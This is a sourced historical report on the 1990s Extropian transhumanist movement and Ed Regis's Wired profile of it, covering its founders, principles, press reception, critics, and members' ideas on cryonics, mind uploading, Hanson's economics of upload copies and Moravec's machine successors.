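# Ed Regis's "Meet the Extropians" (Wired, 1994) and the transhumanist circle it described

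## Who were the Extropians when Wired profiled them?

In October 1994, the technology magazine Wired published "Meet the Extropians", journalist Ed Regis's profile of a small movement centred in California. Its members hoped to use technology to overcome death and the other limits of the human body and mind. Two graduate students, Max More and Tom Morrow, had started the movement six years earlier with a photocopied magazine. Some of the people who later met in its circle came to worry about superintelligent AI, meaning machines that far surpass the best human minds in nearly every field. This report relies on later authors' quotations and retellings of Regis's article. Hughes (2002) credits the article with making the group much more visible in *The Politics of Transhumanism*, a critical account of the movement's politics.

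### The ideas they shared

Extropian philosophy was one form of transhumanism, the view that people can and should use technology to go beyond present human limits. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) traces the word to the biologist Julian Huxley, who in 1957 wanted a name for the belief that humanity could transcend itself as a whole. More gave the word its modern sense in an essay that Hughes dates to 1990. By More's definition, transhumanists share humanism's respect for reason and its concern with this life rather than an afterlife, but they also expect science to radically change the nature of human life. The end point is the posthuman, a being whose capacities far exceed those of present humans.

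The Extropians' hopes rested mostly on four technical ideas. One was cryonics, the practice of preserving people at very low temperature after legal death so that later medicine might revive them. Robert Ettinger launched it with a book in 1962. He reasoned that chemical activity stops when a body is cold enough, so a person in liquid nitrogen could wait until doctors knew how to repair both the freezing damage and whatever had killed them. No existing technology can make these repairs.

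The Extropians used "nanotechnology" to mean building things to atomic precision with machines the size of molecules. K. Eric Drexler, then a research affiliate at MIT, set out the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He regarded ageing as molecular damage, no different in kind from other physical disorders, and thought repair machines inside the body could undo it. This also gave cryonics a proposed mechanism for revival, which it had lacked. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, has argued that such machines are impossible unless they are biological. Bostrom thinks no published critique has found a serious flaw in Drexler's reasoning, but he concedes that mainstream nanotechnology has little to do with Drexler's proposal.

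Uploading means moving a mind from a brain to a computer. This would involve scanning the brain in fine detail, reconstructing its network of neurons from the scan using computational models of each type of neuron, and running the resulting model on a powerful computer. Transhumanists disagree on the philosophical question of whether the original person would survive the move.

The singularity is a predicted break in history, usually the point at which machines smarter than people begin to drive events. The statistician I. J. Good gave the core argument in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and its successors would be better still. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge developed the idea in 1993, a year before the Wired profile, and predicted that people would have the means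 to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Not all Extropians expected a singularity yet. More (1996), in *The Extropian Principles*, attributes the expectation only to "some of us".

### Before the Extropians

Bostrom describes the 1970s and 1980s as a time of many single-topic groups, devoted to life extension, cryonics, space colonies, science fiction or futurism. These groups often had little contact with one another and no common worldview. Cryonics had the worst reputation. Two early cryonics organisations had gone bankrupt and let their patients thaw. A few enthusiasts carried on, chiefly through two organisations that dated from the 1970s, the Alcor Life Extension Foundation (1972) and the Cryonics Institute (1976).

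In the 1960s the futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who was teaching at the New School for Social Research in New York, gathered a group of optimists called the UpWingers. He later renamed himself FM-2030, after the year of his hundredth birthday, by which time he expected humanity to have conquered death. In 1989 he published a book on how to recognise a "transhuman", meaning a transitional human on the way to posthumanity. The signs included prostheses, heavy use of telecommunications, constant travel, in vitro fertilisation and a rejection of traditional family values. Bostrom fairly remarks that nobody ever explained why a nose job and frequent flying would bring someone closer to being posthuman.

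Regis already knew this world when he wrote about it for Wired. His book *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition* (1990) took a humorous look at people building space rockets in their backyards or experimenting with biofeedback machines and psychedelic drugs, and at serious scientists who, in Bostrom's view, had been too influenced by California culture. One chapter follows the efforts of Keith Henson and Alcor to persuade the novelist Robert Heinlein to let them freeze him after his death. Heinlein refused even when they offered to waive the fee. The novelist Spider Robinson later explained, in a reminiscence reprinted in Alcor's *Cryonics* (1994), that Heinlein had asked a friend how he could know that freezing "wouldn't interfere with rebirth".

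Henson went on to write for the second issue of the Extropians' magazine. The magazine reviewed Regis's book in its seventh issue, and More later listed the book among the ten titles he recommended first to anyone who wanted to understand the extropian outlook. So when Regis profiled the movement, its members already knew him as an author, and he had already written about at least one of their contributors.

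### A magazine, a list and an institute

More was born Max O'Connor and grew up in Bristol. Reason's *How 1990s Libertarians Laid the Groundwork for Cryptocurrency* retells the account of his life he gave Wired. As a boy he dreamed of a future in which people had X-ray vision and could walk through walls. As a teenager he looked for such powers in the occult, including astral projection and dowsing. He turned to science and logic when he noticed there was no good evidence for any of it. He earned a degree in philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford. While there, according to The Observer (1995), he became the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor for cryonic suspension.

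He then moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy at the University of Southern California. Reason dates the move to 1987 and Hughes to 1988. The earlier year fits better, since the magazine was already out by the late summer of 1988. In California he took the name Max More as a reminder "always to improve, never to be static", a phrase that Bostrom and Hughes both quote from Regis's article. According to Reason, the new name was a way of marking his arrival. His byline seems to have changed somewhat later. The table of contents in Reboil's *Extropy*, a wiki page on the magazine, lists him as Max T. O'Connor up to the fifth issue and Max More from the sixth.

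At the university he met another graduate student, Tom W. Bell, who took the pen name Tom Morrow. Morrow came up with the word extropy as an opposite to entropy, the tendency of things to run down. It stood for growth in intelligence, order, vitality and the capacity to improve. Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy* lists earlier uses of the term in academic volumes from 1967 and 1978. The two men did not mean it as physics, and the Extropy Institute's later statement of principles described extropy as "only a metaphor" and not a real force.

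The first issue of *Extropy* came out in August or September 1988. More (2001) recalled in an email that he and Morrow made 50 photocopies and gave them to whoever would take them. The early issues ran essays on love, monogamy and psychedelics, and one called "In Praise of the Devil", alongside nanotechnology news and a long series on neural networks. By 1993 the magazine had become more technical, with Hal Finney explaining electronic cash, Ralph Merkle writing on uploading and the roboticist Hans Moravec contributing speculative essays. It ran to 17 issues, the last in 1996.

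An email discussion list followed in 1991, when few people outside universities and technology firms had email. Bostrom thinks the list probably mattered more than anything else the Extropians organised, because many people in the mid-1990s first came across transhumanist ideas there. He says the quality of the postings varied, "putting it mildly", but that the best were well ahead of what had appeared in books or journals. (He is not neutral, since he co-founded a successor organisation.) The more thoughtful regulars he remembers include Finney, the economist Robin Hanson, the Swedish neuroscience student Anders Sandberg and Alexander "Sasha" Chislenko, a computer scientist who had left the Soviet Union. Drexler also joined the community early, as did Mark Miller, the main architect of a hypertext project called Xanadu. According to Hughes, most of the people the list attracted were young,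 well-educated American men, and most were libertarians.

The sources disagree about when More and Morrow founded the Extropy Institute, the non-profit that ran the list and the conferences. Reason gives 1990 and names FM-2030 as a third founding member, while Bostrom and Hughes both give 1992 and name only More and Morrow. More announced the Institute's launch in issue 9 of Extropy, which came out between issue 7, with essays that Hughes dates to 1991, and issue 10, published in early 1993. This favours 1992 for the public launch, though the founders may have agreed on the idea or begun using the name earlier. They had almost no money. More contrasted their start with that of Wired, whose launch advertisements he had seen on the sides of Los Angeles buses.

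### The five principles

Being an Extropian meant subscribing and holding to a set of principles that More wrote and kept revising. The fifth issue carried an "Extropian Declaration" by both founders, the sixth carried the first "Extropian Principles", and the ninth and eleventh carried versions 2.0 and 2.5. By the early 1990s there were five principles, whose initials spelled "BEST DO IT SO". The glosses below follow the fuller explanations in More's version 2.6, from January 1996.

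- Boundless Expansion: seek more intelligence, more wisdom and an unlimited lifespan, and in time spread into space. More denied that natural resources set a fixed limit to growth, because rising prices encourage people to conserve, substitute and invent.
- Self-Transformation: improve oneself continually, morally and intellectually as well as physically, by reason and experiment. The methods on offer ran from meditation and accelerated learning to brain-enhancing chemicals and, before long, direct links between brain and computer. The individual, and not the state, should judge the risks.
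- Dynamic Optimism: expect good outcomes and then act to bring them about. More set this against faith, religious or otherwise, which in his view makes people passive because they wait for some outside power to deliver the future.
- Intelligent Technology: use science to get past the limits that biology and culture impose, and eventually merge with the machines. More asked for "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies" but ranked timidity among the vices.
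- Spontaneous Order: prefer arrangements that arise from voluntary exchange to those that a central authority designs. The idea came largely from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that knowledge lies scattered across society and that market prices bring it together. More found the same pattern in evolution, ecosystems and the brain. The principle also carried most of the movement's libertarian politics.

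More presented the principles as shared attitudes rather than a creed. In 1996 he told readers of the email list that people calling themselves Extropians held these attitudes in common "to various degrees", and the principles include revising one's beliefs and rejecting dogma. The text is still rousing ("Forward! Upward! Outward!"), and More openly wanted it to supply the sense of meaning that religion had given people.

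### Extro 1 and the size of the movement

The Institute held its first conference, Extro 1, in Sunnyvale, in Silicon Valley, in the spring of 1994. Whitaker's *PARTY* (1994), an email notice sent the day before, gave the dates as 30 April to 1 May and the venue as the Sheraton hotel. The later programme in Extropy Institute's *Extro Conferences* gives the start date as 20 April, almost certainly a misprint. According to Hughes, Regis attended the conference, about five months before his profile appeared.

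Moravec gave the keynote, "The Age of Robots", which More published in the conference proceedings. Among the other speakers, Bell asked why anyone should respect the law, Merkle connected cryonics with cryptography, Chris Heward discussed the hormones of ageing, and Romana Machado presented "Five Things You Can Do to Fight Entropy Now". More chaired or joined a panel on how the movement could avoid becoming dogmatic. Hughes also lists Drexler as a speaker, but the Institute's programme does not list him in 1994 and has him as keynote speaker in 1997, so Hughes may have confused the two events.

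Some of those at the conference worked in cryonics. On the Saturday, a 91-year-old member of Alcor died after a heart attack at home in New York, and five of Alcor's staff and suspension team left Sunnyvale early to help preserve the body. The member became Alcor's 28th patient, according to the editor of its magazine.

According to Reason, the community grew from a few dozen people to a couple of hundred by the time the Institute started. The email list could be very quiet. A subscriber signing as NetSurfer (1994) forwarded its automatic statistics for 23 May to 3 June 1994 to another list in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23*. They show 24 messages from 21 people, with More writing 18 per cent of the text. The heading spans twelve days, but the daily averages are correct only if the count covers seven, so the rate was probably three or four messages a day. This was evidently a lull. NetSurfer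 joked that things had calmed down since one talkative member left, and Hughes describes the traffic over the following years as extremely heavy.

At the high end, *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000) credits the magazine with several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997. Goertzel, an AI researcher who knew several Extropians, does not say where the number comes from. More, who had the records, said only that the Institute's paid membership peaked while the magazine was still appearing. The high and low figures can both be right, because reading *Extropy* required much less commitment than posting to the list or flying to Sunnyvale. As late as 2002, Hughes wrote that most people who considered themselves Extropians had never met another one.

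## How did the press portray them, and was the portrait fair?

Journalists in the mid-1990s seem mostly to have presented the Extropians as likeable eccentrics who took their ideas much too far. Cultural critics who wrote about them soon afterwards found the movement selfish and faintly sinister. The journalists probably described the group's hopes and customs fairly accurately. Its politics are harder to characterize, because More denied that Extropians had to be libertarians but conceded that most members might call themselves that.

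### What later authors preserve of the Wired article

Regis's article presented the Extropians' political and technological aims together. In a summary quoted in Keep and Douglas's *The Origin of Tech Species*, a hostile conversation about where Silicon Valley got its ideas, Regis wrote that they wanted to become "superhuman, 'transhuman,' or 'posthuman,' as they like to say", with far greater intellect, memory and physical power. They also wanted a society that ran on freely chosen arrangements and "spontaneous order" rather than on laws the state imposes, and as much control over the physical universe as the laws of nature allow.

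Other authors add a few details. The New Republic's *Inside the Tech Industry's Obsession With Immortality* mentions a future in which people download and preserve human brains. Douglas mentions a party scene and suburban hot tubs. Hughes and Bostrom also quote More telling Regis that he was going to become "smarter, fitter, and healthier".

None of these retellings gives Regis's own verdict on the Extropians' chances or mentions whether he raised objections with them or consulted outside scientists. His tone is also unclear. The New Republic describes the article as enthusiastic, but the phrase "as they like to say" slightly distances Regis from his subjects, and his earlier book on the same world was humorous.

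The evidence of how readers responded is better. More wrote in August 1996 that the article had brought him over 400 emails, almost all of them between curious and "wildly enthusiastic". People who write to the president of a movement are not a fair sample of a magazine's readers, but that was a lot of email for a group with a few hundred paying members. In *Introduction* (1996), Wade Cherrington told the email list that he had first read about the Extropians in that issue of Wired and had followed them for two years before posting. He already liked most of their subjects, but the optimistic philosophy that tied them together was new to him, as were uploading and the singularity. The magazine's staff stayed friendly too. More reported in *BOOK/SOC* (1997) that he had met "quite a few fans" and one "semi-fan" at Wired's anniversary party in January 1997. All this fits Hughes's judgement that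 the article greatly raised the group's visibility.

### The Observer's profile

Five months after the Wired article, the British newspaper The Observer ran a cover story on the movement, Jim McClellan's *The Tomorrow People* (1995). McClellan's reporting is separate from Regis's, and Regis may have seen the movement quite differently.

McClellan spent a Sunday with a group of Extropians in a member's flat in Culver City, Los Angeles. Jay Prime Positive told him that after uploading he would want several bodies, at least one of them female, and several copies of himself. Regina Pancake, who worked for a company that made props for science fiction films and television, had come to the movement through cryonics, which she signed up for after a car crash. The group had met to discuss what to do about the Extropy Institute, which was "just scraping by" in an upstairs room of More's apartment.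 The institute had about 360 paid-up members, and another 500 people followed the email list. These figures, which presumably came from More, are the firmest for the movement's size near the time of the Wired profile.

The members planned a book, courses in future studies and a cable news programme that would report new genes and faster chips instead of disasters. McClellan thought the programme sounded like Soviet bulletins on tractor production, but he didn't say so because everyone was so cheerful.

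McClellan reported that More wanted to privatise the oceans and the air. More argued that anyone can pollute a resource nobody owns without paying for it, whereas an owner would have reason to look after it. He accused environmental activists of exaggerating, often deliberately, but thought Extropians should care about the planet because they expected to live on it for a very long time. He also thought that research on self-organising systems supported free markets, and that the benefits of new technology would eventually reach everyone, not only rich people in the West. McClellan called this last idea Thatcherite.

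The headline writer called the movement a "cult", and McClellan teased it throughout, but he let More respond. More said that his ideas needed no new physics, and that he simply followed a chain of thought further than most people would. McClellan wrote of "being drawn in" by More's calm arguments. He ended by doubting that the Extropians could be dismissed as cranks, because he had heard scientists in respectable American laboratories discuss the same things. The article has small errors (it places More at "Los Angeles University"), but it reads as a fair portrait by an amused outsider. The Ottawa Citizen (1995) reprinted it within a week.

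### Names, a handshake and potluck parties

Outsiders always noticed the names Extropians took. McClellan met or heard of Mark Plus, Simon! D Levy and Jay Prime Positive, and he explained the practice as a first step towards self-transformation. But Romana Machado, a software engineer at Apple who also modelled lingerie, had named herself after a Doctor Who character before she came across More's ideas. More asked McClellan not to interview her, saying she was keener on self-promotion than on extropy. McClellan interviewed her anyway, and she described a more modest ambition than most, to be "the world's most beautiful 83-year-old woman".

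The handshake was real, but members seem to have used it less than the press coverage suggested. McClellan described it as something between a high five and a Star Trek greeting, in which two people link hands and reach upward. Jay's version ended with a leap, but the ceiling in Culver City was too low for it. When someone on the email list joked in 2001 about a secret handshake, another member replied that it was not particularly secret. He thought More had invented it to help make the movement a supportive community, but he could not remember how it went. Amara Graps, in *extropians "handshake"* (2001), could not remember either, though she had seen More do it a couple of times years before. She thought an early press piece in either Wired or the San Jose Metro had described it.

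The surviving invitations suggest fairly tame parties. In February 1994 five people who shared a house they called an "Extropian intentional community" sent *Party with the Nextropians! at Nexus-Lite!* (Machado, Dale, Gordon and colleagues, 1994). It asked guests to bring food and suggest a new name for the house, with prizes for the best. The party also celebrated Machado's appearance in Wired for a program she had written, so the magazine had featured at least one Extropian some eight months before Regis's profile. In April one of the five, Whitaker, invited people to another potluck on the eve of the first conference and asked them not to bring salty nachos. He also welcomed "cypherpunks", programmers who wanted to protect privacy through encryption.

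Some members did experiment with how they lived. By 1995 Machado shared a different house with two other Extropians to "increase each other's productivity", and she told McClellan that she was bisexual and had more than one serious relationship at a time. Max More considered such experiments, like trying smart drugs or a new identity online, very much in the extropian spirit.

### Were they libertarians?

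The early magazine gives good grounds for the label. In the first issue, More and Morrow listed libertarian politics among the topics they would promote. In the fifth, More published "Deep Anarchy", an essay in which he doubted whether "the State" exists at all. In 1991 Morrow published an essay on "Privately Produced Law", an idea he took from the economist David Friedman. Friedman is an anarcho-capitalist, meaning he thinks private firms in a free market could take over everything the state does, including law and policing. More published "Order Without Orderers" the same year. Hughes reads the two 1991 essays as a commitment to radical libertarianism.

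The members mostly agreed with the magazine about their politics. Goertzel wrote in 2000 that the vast majority were radical libertarians who wanted little or no government, and suggested "libertarian transhumanism" as a name for the whole philosophy. In a poll of the email list in February and March 2002, 56 per cent of respondents chose "libertarian" or "anarchist/self-governance". Another 18 per cent were liberal or left-wing in the American sense, 5 per cent were conservative or moderate and 7 per cent were apolitical. The remaining 15 per cent chose "other", and Hughes thinks most of them wanted a minimal state. He says non-libertarians had become more vocal on the list in the late 1990s, so the libertarian share may well have been higher when Wired profiled the group.

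More nevertheless rejected the label as a definition of extropianism. In October 1997 a Dutch transhumanist asked the list for the difference between extropianism and transhumanism, in two words at most. Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at the London School of Economics, answered that extropianism included the doctrine that "something like anarcho-capitalism is a good thing". More objected that the principles had never included libertarianism and conveyed only attitudes and values. The next day Bostrom apologised for what he called a confused description, but asked whether an Extropian did not even have to believe that something broadly like libertarianism was good. He also asked whether someone could be an Extropian and think that a world dictatorship was probably the only way to stop a nanotechnological disaster from ending life on Earth.

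Max More answered the first question by imagining a member who opposes state-owned business and nearly all regulation beyond the enforcement of property rights, but wants taxes to pay for school vouchers and governments to act together on global warming. He said she could be an Extropian but not a libertarian, because libertarians reject all taxation. He considered spontaneous order and self-ownership the essentials. On dictatorship, he allowed that someone who really held that belief might support one temporarily, if survival came first and the dictatorship would not permanently end their extropian hopes. He doubted that anyone on the list believed it, and said that under anything like normal assumptions an Extropian could not advocate dictatorship.

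This defence depends on a very strict definition of "libertarian". The economist Milton Friedman, David's father, also favoured tax-funded school vouchers, and most people would call both him and More's imaginary member libertarians. The list was also not equally open to everyone. Bostrom remembered several people scolding a member, Erik Moeller, for arguing about "basics", which Bostrom took to mean the merits of libertarianism. More thought Moeller's views were too statist to be compatible with extropian attitudes. So "libertarian" describes most of the people and the early magazine well, and only slightly overstates what More required of a member.

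Max More soon softened the wording. Version 3.0 of the principles replaced "spontaneous order" with "open society" and expanded the list from five principles to seven. Hughes dates the change to 2000, but More's text has a 1998 copyright line, so the earlier date is more likely. That would put the revision within about a year of the exchange with Bostrom. The open society principle favours free speech, experiment, the rule of law and "exchange over compulsion". More wrote that Extropians could pursue their goals under many kinds of open society, though not under theocratic, authoritarian or totalitarian rule, and that they did not treat any particular economic structure as an ultimate end.

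Hughes doubted that much had changed, because the reading list More attached to the new version still looked anarcho-capitalist to him. That description is overstated, since only David Friedman argues for doing without a state in the list's economics and society section, which also includes *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, Karl Popper's defence of liberal democracy.

### The critics and the Extropians' replies

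In August 1996 More debated Paulina Borsook, a contributor to Wired, on the magazine's website HotWired. According to Hughes, she accused him of selfishness, elitism and escapism. She later extended her criticism to the whole technology industry in her book *Cyberselfish* (2000). Hughes's text dates the book to 2001, but his references give 2000, and The Christian Science Monitor's review, *The cyberfuture may not compute*, appeared in June 2000. *Cyberjealous*, a hostile review in Mises Daily, quotes a passage from the book in which she expresses concern for "the vulnerable, the ones who weren't able to cash out".

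More took the debate seriously. In *Posthumanity debate on HotWired* (More, 1996), he thanked nine people for editing his posts or suggesting improvements, and he urged list members to join in. In *HotWired posthuman debate* (1996), he reported that a producer had told him the debate had drawn more comments than any earlier one at the same stage. Cherrington thought the extropian side "rocked", but More complained that readers kept raising the "frustrating" accusation that the movement was a cult.

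A week before the debate opened, More had partly accepted the point about selfishness. When a list member argued that nothing in extropian philosophy excluded compassion, More replied that compassion and benevolence deserved "far more emphasis and discussion". He recommended a booklet by the philosopher David Kelley, who defends benevolence as a virtue on grounds of self-interest, an argument that would probably not have satisfied Borsook.

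Goertzel was similarly worried that the Extropians said little about how their gains would reach poorer people, and he doubted that they took the question seriously. His friend Chislenko once told him, only half joking, that sellers should meter air and let people who could not pay suffocate. Goertzel saw this as a harsher form of More's argument for owning the air, though More's concern was pollution. He also remembered Chislenko as always kind and ready to help younger researchers for free.

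As for escapism, More (2000) told another critic in *Full text of my response to Erik Davis from Feedmag* that Extropians did not expect a paradise. He admitted that until recently they had stressed the benefits of new technologies more than the dangers, reasoning that there were already plenty of doomsayers. Hughes criticized the email list for the same imbalance, finding that its members generally dismissed talk of catastrophe.

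The critic Mark Dery attacked the Extropians in his book *Escape Velocity* for what he called "body-loathing". Hughes dates the book to 1997, but More was already discussing it on the list in August 1996. More had answered the charge before the book came out, telling McClellan that he liked his body "a great deal" and that people who uploaded would want new bodies, with something more effective in place of their brains. Other members give Dery's charge mixed support. Machado looked forward to leaving "meat bodies" behind, but she listed care of the body among her five ways to fight entropy, and Jay Prime Positive wanted more bodies.

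Dery had also questioned the roboticist Moravec about the people intelligent machines would leave behind. One list member feared that the public now saw Moravec as the typical Extropian. Max More replied that the public had no single view of Extropians, and that he thought Moravec "quite wrong about what's likely".

Hughes's main charges were elitism and a shortage of women. He wrote that some women had left the email list because of its adolescent, hyper-masculine style of argument. The 2002 poll supports him on the shortage of women. More than 80 per cent of respondents were male and 8 per cent gave their gender as "other", so women made up less than 12 per cent. McClellan's profile gave a different impression, since three of the people he described most fully were women. The poll is less clear on wealth. About a quarter of respondents earned $100,000 a year or more, but 30 per cent earned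 under $10,000, and Hughes presumed that many of these were students.

He also thought it understandable that critics would associate the movement with fascism, since its members admired Nietzsche and hoped for a superior kind of human. More rejected the comparison, pointing to the Extropians' individualism. In an essay that Goertzel quotes, More wrote that his ideal person "will exude benevolence" and would not be a plunderer.

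When Hughes circulated an earlier draft of his essay, More called its tone and apparent intent disturbing. More's one example was a passage in which a European transhumanist found discussion at a European conference more refined than on the Extropians' email list. He objected, fairly, that people are always more polite in person. His reply did not address the points about women or elitism, though he had told McClellan in 1995 that the movement was open to everybody. Hughes was not neutral either. While revising the essay, he became secretary of the World Transhumanist Association, which was more politically mixed, and some Extropians suspected him of trying to move it to the left.

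## What did they expect from AI, uploading and life extension?

The Extropians hoped to avoid death by staying healthy, by cryonics if that failed, and eventually by moving their minds into computers. They disagreed about what would come next. Hanson thought copies of human minds would fill the labour market and drive wages down, while Moravec thought intelligent machines would far surpass human minds. Some of the dates they predicted have passed without the expected changes, but Vernor Vinge's forecast of superhuman intelligence by 2030 could still come true.

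### Life extension and the case for cryonics

*Extropy* published some practical advice on living longer. Reboil's list of its contents includes Fran Finney on exercise and longevity, a two-part interview with the physician Roy Walford, and columns on melatonin. The aim was presumably to stay alive until medicine could do more, and cryonics was for people who died before then.

The case for cryonics starts from the claim that memory and personality depend on the brain's physical structure, above all on how its cells connect. If so, a person is lost as that structure decays, which happens after the heart stops. Cold storage stops the decay. The body doesn't have to be in working order after freezing, as long as enough structure survives for someone to work out how the brain was arranged.

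The plan also depended on Drexler's repair machines. Freezing damages far too many cells for any surgeon to mend, but huge numbers of these machines could in principle enter the tissue and put each part back in place. Cryonics gave people who expected to die before nanotechnology arrived a way to wait for it.

The plan can fail in several ways. Freezing may destroy the fine structure so thoroughly that no machine could work out the original arrangement. The company may go bankrupt, as two early ones did. The repair machines may be impossible, or nobody may care to revive the patients. A supporter can accept all this and still sign up, since burial and cremation offer no chance. That is a reasonable argument for someone who can easily afford the fee, but it doesn't show that the chance is good.

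Max More did not think immortality was certain. In December 1999 he repeated to the email list, in *Enthusiasm and reason* (More, 1999), that he had faced the fact that he might "really and finally die". He suspected that some members were already convinced of their own immortality, and said that this was where extropian thinking ended "and dogma begins". Geoff Smith, a member, replied that he had never seen a transhumanist suggest such a thing, and that the movement needed more zeal and fewer warnings. More conceded that he could not recall anyone calling immortality guaranteed. He worried about a gradual slide from enthusiasm into unrealistic expectations and then into insistence, but thought only a few members were at risk.

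More had also become wary of predicting dates. A reporter had quoted a gerontologist named Butler, who complained that longevity enthusiasts made "outrageous statements that have no basis in fact", and had added that futurists rarely worry about how or when their predictions will come true. *The Problem with Futurism* (Hanson, 1998) quotes More's complaint about this report. More objected that he had declined to tell the reporter when a major breakthrough in life extension would come, because it depended on discoveries whose timing nobody could predict.

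### Uploading and the question of survival

A preserved brain might also be revived as software. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) suggested that many of the first uploads might be cryonics patients, if it were easier to get legal permission to dissect and experiment on their brains. Hanson advised patients who liked the idea to give explicit permission in advance.

Hanson's version of the scan and simulation requires very little understanding of how thought works. Researchers would only have to model small parts of the brain, such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells, well enough to predict how each part changes when its neighbours act on it. The upload should then respond to the same inputs with the same sorts of outputs as the original brain. Hanson compared this to moving a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program, as long as he understands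 its language.

Moravec imagined uploading a living patient. *Pattern Identity*, an essay on the theory behind uploading, retells a procedure he described in 1988, in which a robot surgeon rests its hand on the exposed brain and scans the first few millimetres with microscopic instruments. *Pigs in Cyberspace* (Moravec, 1992), his essay for the tenth issue of *Extropy*, describes a gentler version. It begins with a person who uses remote robot bodies and simulated ones until the original body is hardly worth keeping. As the brain starts to fail, electronic parts replace it bit by bit. At the end nothing biological remains, but in Moravec's telling the person's thoughts and awareness have continued throughout.

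Moravec's slow replacement makes survival look plausible because at no point does the patient seem to die and someone else take over. The opposing argument is that if a scan left the original brain unharmed, the original person would wake up beside the upload and would plainly not have moved anywhere. Destroying the brain during the scan would not seem to change that. Someone who believes that a person is a pattern can reply that both are continuations of the same person, but then has to give up the idea that a person has only one future. The slow version does not settle whether a person would survive a one-off scan, which has no gradual stages.

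Hanson avoided the question of whether an upload would really have feelings. He argued that it would act like the original person, and so as if it had feelings, which would convince many people that it did. Some people would volunteer even if the procedure destroyed their brains. His economic argument requires only those volunteers and customers for the uploads' work.

### Hanson's economics of copies

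After nine years in AI research, Hanson had come to think that designing an intelligent system from scratch might be one of the hardest tasks people ever attempted. Computers might therefore match the brain's raw power long before anyone knew how to program them to think. If brain modelling succeeded before then, human minds would still be the best workers available, and suddenly anyone with enough money could make more of them.

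An upload's copy is ready to work at once because it already has the original's skills, while ordinary workers take about twenty years to raise and train. When Dan Clemmensen asked on the email list why uploads should multiply faster than people, Hanson (1996) answered in *Re: The Poor Masses* that digital things are easy to copy.

His example was a contract lawyer who has become an upload and does not care whether more beings like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living on what it could earn. The copy may even start with a loan for its computer and body, provided its wages cover the repayments and leave enough to live on. The same reasoning applies to each further copy. Each one adds to the supply of contract lawyers and so lowers the wage, and the copying stops only when the wage reaches the lowest level she will accept.

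Competition among uploads pushes pay towards the cost of running one, whatever humans used to earn, as an example with invented figures shows. Human contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year. An upload costs $20,000 a year to run, including the loan. One lawyer who uploads considers life worth living if she has another $5,000 to spend. Her first copy earns more than the $25,000 it needs, so she keeps copying until the wage has fallen to $25,000. A second upload, equally skilled, is content with $1,000 of spending money. Her copies will work for $21,000, so they replace the first lawyer's. If better hardware then halves the running cost to $10,000, the wage drops to $11,000.

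Even if most uploads refused to make copies of themselves, a small minority who were willing could drive wages down, as long as they were too numerous to agree to keep wages up. Hanson expected a large share of all contract lawyers to be copies of one person. Other trades would follow, but more slowly where an upload had to learn the job first or where having a body mattered. He thought janitors would be safe for longer than programmers.

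Hanson then argued that the uploads' values would change. Those who accepted low pay and hard lives would make the most copies, and lenders would seek them out as the most likely to repay. Most uploads would soon descend from the few initial volunteers with the most extreme attitudes. These uploads would probably also be relaxed about ending a copy. Some people would see shutting down a day-old copy as death, and others as no worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much. Hanson expected the second attitude to spread. If he was right, selection would favour the people least troubled by the dispute over survival, whether or not they had the better argument.

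Hanson did not expect uploads to become as poor as they could, because a lineage that copied itself recklessly would run out of money. Selection should favour whatever brought the best long-term return, including some leisure if it made workers more productive. Conditions might still be grim, since thieves who stole one copy could make millions more and torture them into working as slaves. For this reason, Hanson thought uploads might want skulls that self-destructed when someone broke in.

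The essay is also playful, and Hanson wondered which copies one should send Christmas cards to. He imagined uploads in bodies 7 millimetres tall that would glow like Tinkerbell. He calculated that they could think and move about 260 times faster than humans, and that billions could live in a single high-rise with enough power and cooling.

Wages would fall for ordinary people too, but Hanson thought almost everyone could still end up richer. In the invented example, suppose clients go from hiring 1,000 lawyers at $100,000 to hiring 10,000 at $21,000. Spending on lawyers rises from $100 million to $210 million. Human lawyers get little of that as pay, but they can share in it by owning part of the firms that lend to uploads or build their hardware. Hanson therefore advised readers to spread their savings widely, and even to sell shares in their future wages. If voters wanted to protect the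 losers, he preferred taxing uploads and copies to banning them. He thought a ban would only move the work to another country, and the delay would make computers cheaper, so that copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill nearly every job.

The wage argument is strong if copying is cheap, the law allows it, and one worker can stand in for another. The claim that nearly everyone could gain is weaker, because many people own little besides their ability to work. Hanson also admitted that people might not diversify their savings and that politicians often miss such deals.

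Hanson also accepted that life after uploading might be worse in some ways. In June 1997 Hal Finney pointed out that competition would push people to run their brains as fast as possible, even though the quality of life would mostly be lower for a very fast brain. In *Re: advantages of uploading*, Hanson (1997) compared this to the change from herding to farming. By most accounts farmers ate worse and worked harder than nomads, but farming supported vastly more people, and most people alive today descend from farmers.

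### Moravec's successors

Hanson's scenario depends on AI being hard enough that human minds stay worth copying. Moravec did not think AI would be that hard. His keynote at Extro 1 had the same title as his paper from the year before, *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993), and probably made much the same case. In the paper, he compared the development of machines with the evolution of animals. He wrote that industrial machinery without computers behaved about as flexibly as single-celled organisms, and that the best robots of the day were like simple invertebrates. He expected a thousandfold rise in computing power during the 1990s to allow robots as competent as reptiles. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) expected robots that learn like mammals within the next half century.

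In "Pigs in Cyberspace" Moravec took the idea much further. He predicted that machines would settle space because they are better suited to it than people. As they ran out of empty territory, they would compete by using matter more efficiently, until nearly everything they occupied was computing. He estimated that a human mind would take no more than 10^15 bits, or 10^18 with a body and surroundings, so a city of a million people would need 10^24. If every hundred atoms stored one bit, the solar system's 10^56 atoms could hold 10^30 such cities, far more than the number of stars in the visible universe.

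Uploaded people could live there, but they would not do well. Programs would trade their work for memory and computing time, and those that could not earn enough would shrink and vanish. A human mind would also have to pay for a simulated body and for translating its surroundings into sights and sounds. Moravec compared such a mind to someone in a deep-diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. To save money, people would first drop the simulated body, then buy better mental parts from the AIs, and finally turn into something no longer human. Hanson and Moravec both imagined a free market of digital minds and thought competition would change those minds drastically, though in Hanson's essay the winners are still copies of people.

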